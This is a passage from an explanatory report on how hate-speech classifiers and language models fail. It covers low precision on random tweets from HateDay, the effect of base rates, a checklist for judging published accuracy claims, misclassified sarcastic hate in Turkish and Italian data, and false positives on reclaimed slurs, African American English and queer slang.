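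Wang and Song tested only Chinese models, in English, with artificial sentences and one alternative prompt, so their exact figures may not hold for other models or real tweets. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) offers some support by comparing eight language models across ten target groups. Detection was weakest for hate against women (average score 0.57) and strongest for hate against LGBTQ+ people (0.69). But unless the sentences are matched across groups, such a difference may come from the texts.

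### A random day of tweets

All these tests use texts that somebody selected or wrote. Tonneau and colleagues instead drew the tweets for *HateDay* at random from the 375 million posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. They took 20,000 original tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them.

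On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. For every hateful tweet, there were between 2.5 (in French) and 19 (in Portuguese) offensive ones.

Tonneau and colleagues then ran publicly available classifiers on these tweets, on academic corpora and on HateCheck. Average precision across models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic corpora and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table shows the classifier that did best on the random tweets in each language. HateCheck has no Indonesian or Turkish version.

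| Language | Best classifier | Academic corpora | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | Free classifier | 64.3% | 97.2% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| Arabic | Perspective | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
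| English | Perspective | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | Perspective (language not supported) | 31.4% | – | 6.5% |

The final classifier from *Learning from the Worst* had an average precision in English of 98.7% on HateCheck, 55.3% on academic corpora and 4.2% on random tweets. A developer choosing by HateCheck score would have preferred it to Perspective, whose average precision on the random tweets was more than twice as high.

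These percentages exaggerate how much worse the classifiers became at telling hate from other text. A random ranking would score about 69% on the English HateCheck but only 0.4% on the English sample of random tweets, where hate is far rarer. Perspective's 10.1% on the random tweets is therefore about 25 times the chance score, compared with 1.4 times for its 95.1% on HateCheck. But this doesn't help a moderator who has to read the flagged tweets, since most of them will still be harmless.

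### Why precision falls when hate is rare

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful, as well as on the classifier. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. If it and recall stay the same, then:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / [recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and reads 100,000 tweets.

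| Prevalence | Hateful tweets | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 0.7% | 700 | 560 | 4,965 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 200 | 160 | 4,990 | 3% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. A paper that tested it on a balanced corpus could truthfully report a precision of 94%, but on a platform with a prevalence of 0.7%, nine out of ten flags would be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.56%, or about one harmless tweet in 180.

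The false positive rate also changes with the sample. Corpora built from keyword searches are full of insults and swearing, which are easy to mistake for hate, while a random sample contains many greetings and football scores, which are easy to classify correctly. A rate measured on a keyword-based corpus may be too high for Twitter as a whole. It is safer to measure the rate on a random sample of harmless tweets, which is easy to collect because nearly all tweets are harmless.

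### What else went wrong on HateDay

Hateful tweets were rare, but the classifiers also mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, and on average 32% were offensive but not hateful. These outnumbered the hateful tweets in the English, Arabic and Portuguese samples, and in the American and Kenyan ones. Other false positives quoted hate speech, differed from a hateful sentence by a few letters, or were replies that might have been hateful in context, which the annotators couldn't see.

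The hate that classifiers missed was often political. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hateful, and these made up as much as 66% of the hate in German. Most definitions of hate speech exclude political groups, so a classifier may have missed these tweets because it was trained on a narrower definition. Hate against women was also overrepresented among the misses in seven of the 12 samples, as were tweets that annotators had disagreed on.

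The classifiers performed better where the targets covered by academic corpora more closely matched the targets of real hate (correlation 0.76). Performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. These results are only suggestive because they cover just 12 languages and countries. They would help explain why the classifiers did badly in English, which has by far the most training data, and better on tweets from India, where average precision reached 42.9%.

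The definition of hate speech can't fully explain the poor results, though. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a larger study of tweets from the same day, Tonneau and colleagues used Twitter's own policy, which did not count political groups as protected. Under that policy only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, but Perspective did hardly any better in English.

### How many tweets people would have to read

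If nobody can trust the flags, people have to check them. Tonneau and colleagues calculate the share of all tweets that moderators would need to review as:

share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

At a prevalence of 0.7%, about 5.5% of the tweets flagged by the invented classifier would be hateful (0.80 × 0.007 / 0.101). With the real classifiers, moderators would have had to read at least 10% of the day's tweets to catch over 80% of the hateful ones. For English, 10% is 5.1 million tweets. In Turkish, reading 10% would have caught only about 40% of the hateful tweets. Reading 1% would have caught between 20% and 40% in most languages and countries.

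The scores are still useful for deciding what to read first. In the larger study, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores.

### How far to trust the HateDay results

The samples contain few hateful tweets, from 430 in India down to 31 in Kenya, so the results for single languages and countries are rough. Perspective's 10.1% in English, for example, has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The samples also come from one platform on one day, and an election or a terrorist attack would change the amount of hate and its targets. The platforms' own classifiers, which can use a writer's history and the rest of a conversation, may do better than the public ones.

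The weakest part of *HateDay* is its test of language models. Tonneau and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters, using a single short prompt that didn't define hate. They ran the prompt three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. Only four scores were possible, so thousands of tweets must have tied, which makes a good ranking almost impossible. The finding that trained classifiers beat prompted ones is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

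GPT-5.1, the much stronger model in their later study, also had very low precision. It is about a year old, and newer models may separate hate from insults better. But the annotators often disagreed with each other (Fleiss's kappa was 0.50 overall and 0.42 in English), so even a model that applied the policy perfectly would disagree with many of the labels on borderline tweets.

Testing a newer model properly would also take a larger sample. The 30,000 random English tweets in the later study include only 58 hateful ones. If a model caught 80% of them, the margin of error on its recall would be about ten percentage points, so a model with a true recall of 85% could appear worse than one with 75%.

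### Judging a published accuracy figure

Suppose a company advertises a hate-speech classifier with "96% accuracy". A buyer, or a researcher who wants to cite the figure, can check it as follows.

1. Ask for precision, recall and F1 for the hateful class, since accuracy is misleading when hate is rare. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b had an accuracy of 76% on one corpus but a macro-F1 of only 48%. On another corpus, both figures were above 90%.

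2. Find the share of hateful posts in the test set, and recalculate precision for the share expected in use. If the paper gives only precision, recall and prevalence, the false positive rate is recall × prevalence × (1 − precision) / [precision × (1 − prevalence)].

3. Check how the researchers split the data. They should have separated the authors, removed duplicates, and split the corpus before copying any examples or learning any features. They should also have chosen the threshold on other posts. A test on later posts is better than a random split.

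4. Consider whether the model has already seen the test. Large language models train on much of the public internet, which includes most published corpora. *HateModerate* (2023), which tests classifiers against a platform's content rules, kept only newly created data in its test set for this reason. A sudden drop on fresh examples of the same kind is a warning sign.

5. Look for a result on a second corpus with a similar definition, and for results on functional tests. A poor HateCheck result is a good reason to reject a classifier, but a good one isn't enough to accept it.

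6. Look for results by target group, preferably with identical sentences. Many papers don't have them. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies, of which only 36% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

7. Count the hateful posts behind the figure. A recall of 80% measured on 50 posts could easily be 70% or 90%. Check how far the annotators agreed, too.

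8. Test the classifier on a random sample of the posts it will actually read. At a prevalence of 0.7%, finding 100 hateful tweets means labelling about 14,000. A team that can't afford this can label a few hundred flagged tweets to estimate precision, and use a weighted sample for a rough estimate of recall.

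## Errors on sarcasm

A sarcastic writer means something different from the literal sense of the words, usually to mock or criticise. Classifiers that do well on literal text can therefore misclassify sarcastic tweets. These errors are also hard to measure, because people often disagree about whether a tweet is sarcastic.

### How sarcasm misleads a classifier

Annotators for the 2014 SemEval competition labelled "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday" negative, even though its only emotional word is "thanks". Readers recognise the sarcastic complaint because they know that few people want to work on Sundays, but a word list doesn't include that knowledge. VADER, which relies on such a list, gives "Great, another Monday" a positive score of 0.62.

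Readers can recognise some sarcastic sentences from the wording alone. Zeng and Li (2022), in *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing*, give the example of telling people how considerate they were to make so much noise while you were asleep. Others depend on context outside the tweet. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, collected a tweet that thanks an author for being so entertaining at a book signing in Edinburgh. The person who wrote it explained that the author had accused them of lying about having a flight to catch. *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (Kader, Nujat and colleagues, 2022) notes that written text also lacks the tone of voice and facial expressions that reveal sarcasm in conversation.

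Hate-speech classifiers can miss hate phrased as praise. Frenda, Patti and Rosso, in *Killing me softly*, quote an Italian tweet about a 27-year-old Moroccan whom the police suspected of dealing drugs. The writer calls him a typical foreign "resource" and expresses admiration for his mother. All the evaluative words are positive, but the writer uses one suspect to sneer at immigrants in general.

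The opposite error is to flag harmless sarcasm. Zeng and Li describe a theory in which an ironic speaker echoes someone else's opinion to show distance from it. In the invented tweet "Yes, and refugees made it rain on my wedding too", the writer mocks people who blame refugees for everything by imitating their hostility. *SarcasTraps* includes a similar case from a Turkish forum. Under a title asking whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, someone replied that minibus and taxi drivers do.

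### How far sentiment scores fall

The best-known measurement of sarcasm's effect on sentiment scores comes from *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2014), which tested 50 systems on 1,853 ordinary tweets and on 86 tweets whose writers had added the hashtag #sarcasm. Each system's score is the average of its F1 for positive tweets and its F1 for negative tweets.

| System | Ordinary tweets | Sarcastic tweets |
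|---|---|---|
| TeamX | 71.0 | 56.5 |
| coooolll | 70.1 | 46.7 |
| RTRGO | 70.0 | 47.1 |
| NRC-Canada | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| TUGAS | 69.0 | 52.9 |
| Average of the ten best on ordinary tweets | 68.8 | 52.2 |
| Calling every tweet positive | 34.6 | 27.7 |

The ten best systems scored an average of 16.5 points lower on sarcastic tweets than on ordinary ones, but sarcasm did not cause all of the loss. Only 11% of the ordinary tweets were negative, compared with 47% of the sarcastic ones, so a system that favoured positive labels would have lost points anyway. Even labelling every tweet positive lost seven points. The score of any single system is also imprecise, because there were only 86 sarcastic tweets.

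Rosenthal and colleagues assumed that sarcasm reverses a tweet's sentiment, but their annotators, who did not see the hashtag, labelled 33 of the 86 sarcastic tweets positive. Reversing the score of every such tweet would therefore have created new errors.

Later systems did not all score lower on sarcastic tweets. In the 2015 competition, the winning system scored 64.8 on the whole test set and 53.6 on the 75 tweets that annotators considered sarcastic, but the fourth-placed system scored slightly higher on the sarcastic tweets than overall. *NILC-USP at SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2017) reports an F1 of 59.5 on that year's tweets and 33.9 on the sarcastic tweets from 2014. The same system scored only 38.1 on text messages, so it did badly on unfamiliar material even without sarcasm.

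More recent work provides little evidence that sentiment classifiers detect sarcasm without being trained to. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) took an encoder model trained on TweetEval's sentiment data and ran it on 3,468 tweets from a later version of iSarcasm. Its average confidence was 0.741 on sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on the others. The difference is statistically significant but too small to be useful. Shroff's test statistic implies that, given a random sarcastic tweet and a random non-sarcastic one, the classifier would be less confident about the sarcastic one only about 55% of the time. The tweets have no sentiment labels, so the experiment could not measure the classifier's error rate.

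Shroff also proposes that a classifier withhold its answer when its confidence is below 0.6. On 5,000 Yelp reviews, this set aside 14% of the texts and raised accuracy on the rest from 82.2% to 88.9%. Shroff chose the threshold on the same reviews, which probably inflates the result. The method would miss most errors on sarcastic tweets if the classifier is nearly as confident on them as on other texts.

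### Who decides that a tweet is sarcastic

Researchers have usually found sarcastic tweets by searching for #sarcasm, and many of the corpora that Kader and colleagues list rely on such hashtags. The hashtag is free and comes from the writer, but it is a poor label. People can use it to discuss sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me". They may also add it mainly when readers would otherwise miss the joke, so a classifier trained on tagged tweets may learn only one kind of sarcasm. Zeng and Li cite a study in which trained linguists judged as few as 16% of the tweets tagged #sarcasm to be unambiguously sarcastic.

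The other common method is to ask readers whether a tweet is sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy compared the two methods on a 2013 corpus by Riloff and colleagues, who had removed any sarcasm hashtags before annotators judged the tweets. Of the 831 tweets that originally had such a hashtag and were still available, the annotators had labelled 486, or 58%, as not sarcastic.

For iSarcasm, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to label their own tweets. Each participant supplied one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets, explained why the first was sarcastic and rewrote it without sarcasm. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one for the survey, and a linguist removed those with unclear explanations. This left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. None contained #sarcasm or a similar tag, so a hashtag search would have missed them.

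Three readers then labelled each tweet in the test set. The table compares their majority label with the writer's.

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer: sarcastic** | 61 | 26 |
| **Writer: not sarcastic** | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were sincere, which gives an F1 of 0.62 against the writers' labels. The readers also agreed poorly with one another, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39.

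Software did much worse. Oprea and Magdy tested seven neural networks, including the best published systems of the time. The most successful had an F1 of 0.87 on a corpus labelled by hashtag but 0.36 on iSarcasm. A program that labelled every tweet in iSarcasm's test set sarcastic would have scored 0.32. These networks are older than the encoder models developers use now, so the exact scores matter less than the gap between scores on the two kinds of label.

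The right label depends on the purpose. A company measuring customer satisfaction needs to know what the writer meant. For hate speech, Oprea and Magdy argue that it also matters how different audiences may interpret a tweet, since a joke that readers take as a sincere attack can still do harm. Those interpretations vary with culture. In a study Oprea and Magdy cite, Indian annotators disagreed with American ones about sarcasm in American tweets more than annotators of the same nationality disagreed with each other.

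### Sarcastic hate in Turkish

Most hate-speech corpora do not record whether a text is sarcastic, so researchers can't use them to measure how sarcasm affects a classifier. Metin and Keküllüoğlu created *SarcasTraps* for this purpose. Between April and June 2026, they collected entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish forum where people post short comments under a shared title. They looked for discussions of Greeks, Jews or Israelis, and immigrants or refugees, and chose titles likely to attract hostility. For example, they might read a title about an influx of Syrians but would skip one about Syrian cuisine.

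Three native speakers labelled each entry for hate and for sarcasm. When an entry was sarcastic, they first worked out what the writer meant and then judged whether that meaning was hateful. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for hate and 0.66 for sarcasm before they discussed their disagreements. The 479 entries fall into four groups:

| | Not sarcastic | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hateful** | 124 | 107 |
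| **Hateful** | 154 | 94 |

One of the sarcastic hateful entries appears under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach. The writer calls the Syrians brothers who are tired from the war and asks whether they shouldn't enjoy the sea a little. A classifier that relied on the literal meaning would misclassify the entry as sympathetic to refugees.

Metin and Keküllüoğlu fine-tuned two encoder models, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, on each of two Turkish hate-speech corpora. One corpus, by Mayda and colleagues, covers 22 target groups, and the other, SU-HS, covers four subjects, including refugees. They trained each model five times on each corpus, with different random starting points, and averaged the results. They also prompted GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) zero-shot, giving them a definition of hate speech. In the table below, "literal" means not sarcastic. The false positive rates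 follow from the published precision and recall, and those for the encoders are approximate.

| Model | F1, literal | F1, sarcastic | Recall, literal | Recall, sarcastic | False positive rate, literal | False positive rate, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, trained on SU-HS | 0.83 | 0.48 | 79% | 37% | 15% | 14% |
| BERTurk, trained on Mayda | 0.83 | 0.48 | 82% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
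| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on SU-HS | 0.77 | 0.42 | 68% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on Mayda | 0.74 | 0.39 | 66% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

GPT-4.1's recall on the literal entries was 0.987, so it found 152 of the 154 hateful ones. Its precision was 0.826, so it flagged 152 / 0.826 = 184 entries in total. Of these, 32 were harmless, which is 26% of the 124 harmless literal entries. On the sarcastic entries, it found 77 of the 94 hateful ones. Its precision was 0.566, so it flagged 77 / 0.566 = 136 in total. Of these, 59 were harmless, which is 55% of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries.

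The encoders mostly failed by missing hate. Their recall fell by 34 to 42 percentage points, while three of the four flagged harmless sarcasm about as often as harmless literal text. Many of the hateful entries they missed contained mock praise or implied threats. The encoders' F1 on the literal entries was 0.74 to 0.83, not far from their scores on the corpora they had trained on, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the drop.

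GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 found most of the sarcastic hate but flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, often political comments or criticism. Both had higher F1 scores than the encoders, but labelling every sarcastic entry hateful would have given an F1 of 0.64, only slightly below GPT-4.1's score and slightly above Llama 3.3's. A platform that deletes posts automatically might therefore prefer an encoder, because it would remove fewer harmless posts.

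Comparing several models would not reliably reveal these errors. All four encoder combinations missed 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, and 23 entries went undetected in all 20 training runs. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 flagged the same 46 harmless sarcastic entries. A system that sent posts to moderators only when similar models disagreed would miss all of these cases.

*SarcasTraps* is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-4.1's false positive rates on literal and sarcastic entries. The margin of error is about eight percentage points for literal entries and nine for sarcastic ones, much less than the difference. Sarcasm alone may not have caused it, because the sarcastic and literal entries are different texts, and the sarcastic ones may also be more political or contain fewer slurs. A stricter test would be to rewrite each sarcastic entry literally, as the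 writers in iSarcasm did with their own tweets, and compare the results for the two versions.

The entries also don't represent everyday sarcasm, since they come from one language and one forum, and none are tweets. If GPT-4.1's error rates applied to 1,000 sarcastic posts, ten of them hateful, it would flag about eight hateful posts and 545 harmless ones. The real number of false positives would probably be far lower, because most sarcasm is about things like late trains rather than refugees. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best language models of late 2026, which may recognise more of the jokes.

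### Testing the remedies

Reversing a classifier's label whenever a post is sarcastic would often give the wrong result, even with a perfect sarcasm detector, because sarcastic posts can be hateful or not. In *SarcasTraps*, 94 sarcastic entries are hateful and 107 are not. Current sarcasm detectors also make errors. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, prompted zero-shot, scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on three sarcasm benchmarks. Three more elaborate prompting methods did slightly worse on average, while a system that split the task into steps and combined the answers with a small trained model did better.

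Multi-task learning is more promising because the classifier can learn when sarcasm accompanies hate. In *When Sarcasm Hurts*, Frenda, Patti and Rosso (2023) added information about sarcasm to a hate-speech classifier for Italian tweets about minorities. They report that this improved detection and beat the best previous results on the corpus they used. The gain may not carry over to other material, since they report it for one corpus on one subject.

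A model that learns about sarcasm and hostility together may also confuse the two. *The unbearable hurtfulness of sarcasm*, by Frenda, Cignarella and colleagues, reports that hurtful language was common in sarcastic Italian tweets and that knowledge of such language improved sarcasm detection. But the errors showed that hostility itself could lead a model to label a text sarcastic. A developer who adds sarcasm as a second task should therefore check plain insults and harmless jokes separately.

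In *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) trained a BERT-based model first on about 104,000 Reddit comments labelled for sarcasm and then on hate speech. They tested it on ETHOS, a set of 998 online comments, and on the tweets from *Latent Hatred*.

| Test | Precision, without and with sarcasm training | Recall, without and with | Reported F1, without and with |
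|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.76 → 0.82 |
| *Latent Hatred*, all hate | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| *Latent Hatred*, implicit hate only | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.73 → 0.66 | 0.60 → 0.60 |

The large gain on ETHOS is weak evidence that sarcasm training helps. According to the sample sizes Cabrera and colleagues give, the improved model had trained on 126,639 texts, the total for the sarcasm comments, *Latent Hatred* and ETHOS together. The model without sarcasm training had trained only on ETHOS. The extra hate-speech tweets from *Latent Hatred* could explain much of the improvement.

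The comparison on implicit hate is more relevant, because implicit hate often resembles sarcasm. In this comparison, the model flagged fewer harmless tweets after sarcasm training but missed more hate. The published F1 did not change, although the published precision and recall after training would give an F1 of 0.62. Missing more hate would not help with the encoders' main weakness in *SarcasTraps*, which was low recall. *Latent Hatred* has a separate category for ironic hate, which includes sarcasm, but Cabrera and colleagues give no results for it, so it is unclear whether the model got better at detecting sarcastic hate.

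The remaining remedy is to give the classifier information from outside the tweet. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), an earlier paper by Oprea and Magdy, did this with the writer's earlier tweets. They represented each one as a list of numbers and gave the classifier a weighted average of these lists along with the new tweet. A person who never says anything kind about a football club is probably being sarcastic when they praise its defence. Kader and colleagues report that the method did poorly on the corpus labelled by readers, possibly because the readers had misunderstood the writers. A writer's habits may help to predict what they meant but not how strangers will interpret it.

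*Personalized Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2023) found that combining the writer's history with the surrounding conversation was important. A reply such as "What a lovely welcome" reads as sincere under a photograph of volunteers but as sarcastic under a video of an attack on a refugee hostel. Corpora of isolated tweets, such as OLID, can't be used to train or test this method.

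Using an author's history is especially risky in hate-speech detection. As the corpus of Waseem and Hovy showed, a classifier can score well by recognising a few hateful accounts, and it might then flag everything those people write. New accounts also have no history, and storing old tweets raises privacy problems. Using the conversation around a tweet is easier to justify, since a moderator would normally read it anyway.

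It is still unclear how far context would reduce errors on sarcastic hate. Metin and Keküllüoğlu cite earlier work in which an entry's title helped software detect sarcasm on Ekşi Sözlük. In *SarcasTraps*, however, the encoders received the title along with each entry and still missed most of the sarcastic hate. A team with access to whole threads could measure the benefit by labelling a few hundred sarcastic replies and running the same classifier on them with and without the preceding tweet.

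## Errors on reclaimed slurs and in-group speech

Reclamation is the use of a slur by members of the group it targets, to express pride, solidarity or affection. As with sarcasm, the writer doesn't intend the word's usual meaning, so a classifier that relies on that meaning will mislabel the tweet, typically as hateful. These false positives affect the same people that hate-speech policies are meant to protect.

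### Who is speaking to whom

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three reclaimed words: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). They use the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between pride and insular reclamation. Pride reclamation turns a slur into an acceptable name for the group, as has largely happened with "queer". In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, members of the group use the slur to express camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group.

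A tweet's text often doesn't show whether a slur is being used in a reclaimed sense. The invented tweet "So the queers are taking over the park again on Saturday" could be an invitation from the organiser of a Pride picnic or a complaint from a hostile neighbour. A classifier that receives only the text lacks the information about the writer that would let a reader tell which it is.

People also struggle to tell from an isolated sentence whether its writer belongs to the group it mentions. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected examples of queer slang from Reddit, film and television subtitles, and podcasts. They compared the labels of 33 volunteers, of various genders and sexualities, with those of their main annotator. Agreement on whether a sentence was harmful was fairly good (0.66 on the AC1 measure), but agreement on whether its writer belonged to the group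 was only 0.22.

Knowing the author's identity doesn't always settle the meaning either. One trans person interviewed by Chance and colleagues did not reclaim the f-slur because they felt it belonged to gay men. Members of a group can also use a slur to insult one another. Some uses have nothing to do with the group. In Britain, for example, the same word also means a cigarette. Perspective's identity-attack score for a post about smoking 20 of them at once was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it.

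### How the word becomes the offence

Classifiers tend to learn from hate-speech corpora that a slur is hateful whoever uses it. Davidson's corpus and the "boosted" part of Founta's consist of tweets chosen for the words they contain. The annotators judged the text without knowing who had written it, and many had little experience of the communities concerned.

Suppose a training corpus has 1,000 tweets containing a slur, 600 of them hostile and 400 reclaimed. Annotators unfamiliar with the reclaimed meaning mark 350 of the 400 as hateful. Now 950 of the 1,000 tweets are labelled hateful, so a classifier that finds no other useful clue in a tweet will learn to score it 0.95. Correct labels would lower the score to 0.60, still above the usual threshold of 0.5. Better labels help only if the classifier also learns which surrounding words distinguish the two uses, and sometimes the text contains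 no such words.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, cite a case in which the toxicity model behind the New York Times comments section ranked tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Three of the four classifiers in the first HateCheck tests also failed on reclaimed slurs.

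### African American English and queer slang

Two 2019 studies, one led by Maarten Sap and the other by Thomas Davidson, found that hate-speech classifiers were also biased against tweets in African American English and tweets by Black users. Sap's team found that teaching annotators about race and dialect before labelling reduced the bias.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, investigated which features of the dialect cause the problem. They fine-tuned one BERT classifier on Davidson's corpus and another on Founta's, then ran both on 50,000 tweets that a dialect classifier had scored as at least 90% likely to be African American English. The Davidson-trained classifier labelled 28.5% of the tweets offensive and 0.9% hateful, while the Founta-trained one labelled 19.9% abusive and 5.4% hateful.

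They then took about 6,000 of the tweets that contained swear words (they counted the n-word as one) and replaced the swear words with milder words such as "man", "people" or "butt".

| Training corpus | Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hateful | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Founta | Hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| Founta | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |

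With the classifier trained on Founta's corpus, rewording removed four-fifths of the "hateful" labels and brought their rate down to about that of the full 50,000 tweets. Grammar had little effect, as tweets with "ain't", or with "be" for a habitual action ("he be working out"), got much the same labels as the others.

The experiment shows which words trigger a flag within the dialect, but it can't explain the whole gap between dialects because it included no tweets in Standard American English. Nobody had labelled the 50,000 tweets for hate, so some of the flags may have been correct. In a check of 50 tweets, the rewording removed all the swearing and kept the meaning in only 78%, which may be one reason why so many reworded tweets still counted as offensive.

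These figures are for classifiers several years old, but the tests by Okpala and Cheng and by Wang and Song found related problems in newer models.

Dorn and colleagues studied gender-queer writers, their term for transgender and non-binary people. They started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and picked out apparently harmless uses of slurs that the classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They removed the slur from each one to make 109 templates, then inserted eight different slurs into them. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if written by a member of the targeted group, and whether it would be harmful if written by someone outside it.

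Dorn and colleagues tested five models. They gave the language models the text alone, the text with the author's identity, or both with an instruction to reason step by step. On texts that showed signs of an in-group author, no language model had an F1 above 0.24. Adding the author's identity and the instruction to reason brought only limited improvement.

A model could have an F1 this low and still judge most of these texts correctly, because harmful texts by in-group authors must be rare. Under the study's definition, most kinds of harm, including the use of a slur as an insult, count only if the author is an outsider. If five texts in 100 were harmful and a model flagged those five and 30 others, its F1 for harmful texts would be only 0.25, although it had judged 70 of the 100 correctly. The templates are also harder than average, because they come from tweets that another classifier had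 already scored as toxic. The finding that models flag many harmless texts by gender-queer people is sound, but the F1 is a poor guide to how many they flag.

Veloso and colleagues measured false positive rates by running two classifiers on 3,405 sentences that annotators had judged harmless. A version of HateBERT flagged 31.2% of them. The other classifier, which the developers of the Dolma corpus use to filter training data for language models, flagged 7.8%. Sentences with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, but some without any slur scored just as high, including ones with drag slang such as "throw shade". Both classifiers are small, and larger models may do better.

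### How far do community members agree?

A common remedy is to let members of the targeted group label the data. Chance and colleagues tested whether this gives reliable labels for three reclaimed slurs, the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. They chose 100 posts for each word from Twitter and existing datasets. The 21 annotators came from professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word they worked on. Six annotators labelled the f-word posts, six the n-word posts and nine the b-word posts.

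The annotators answered seven questions about each post. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for four of the questions. In the first row, the two kinds of reclamation count as one answer.

| Question | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, supposing that the author is in the group? | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Should a model report the post as hate speech if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
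| Should it do so if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

Chance and colleagues also give an overall alpha for each word, apparently averaged over all seven questions, of 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. All the annotators agreed on only 11% to 13% of the posts when judging whether a slur was reclaimed.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method. The annotators received no training and gave their own opinions, the descriptive approach that also produced low agreement in Röttger's experiment. A detailed rulebook might raise agreement, but whoever wrote it would have to decide whose idea of acceptable use to follow. The annotators also had little context. Two people read a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

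The sample is small and unusual, and the figures would change with other annotators. It is still good evidence that recruiting a few members of a community doesn't guarantee a correct label. Developers who recruit them should record each member's vote as well as the majority view.

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' judgments with Perspective's identity-attack score. For each post, they took the absolute difference between the score and the share of annotators who would report it as hate speech. If two of six annotators would report a post and its score is 0.75, the difference is 0.42. The table gives the average differences.

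| Assumed author | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the group | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Outsider | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Perspective's score isn't designed to predict the share of people who would object, so a difference in a single cell is hard to interpret. Comparing the two rows is more informative because the posts and scores are the same in both. For the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to the annotators' judgments when they imagined an outsider writing the post, but far off when they imagined a Black author. Every post with the word scored at least 0.40, in effect as if an outsider had written it. For the other two words, the author's assumed identity made much less difference.

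### An audit of eight newer systems

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same 300 posts to test eight possible replacements for Perspective: four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The correct answer for each post was the annotators' majority vote on whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. About 59% counted as reclaimed.

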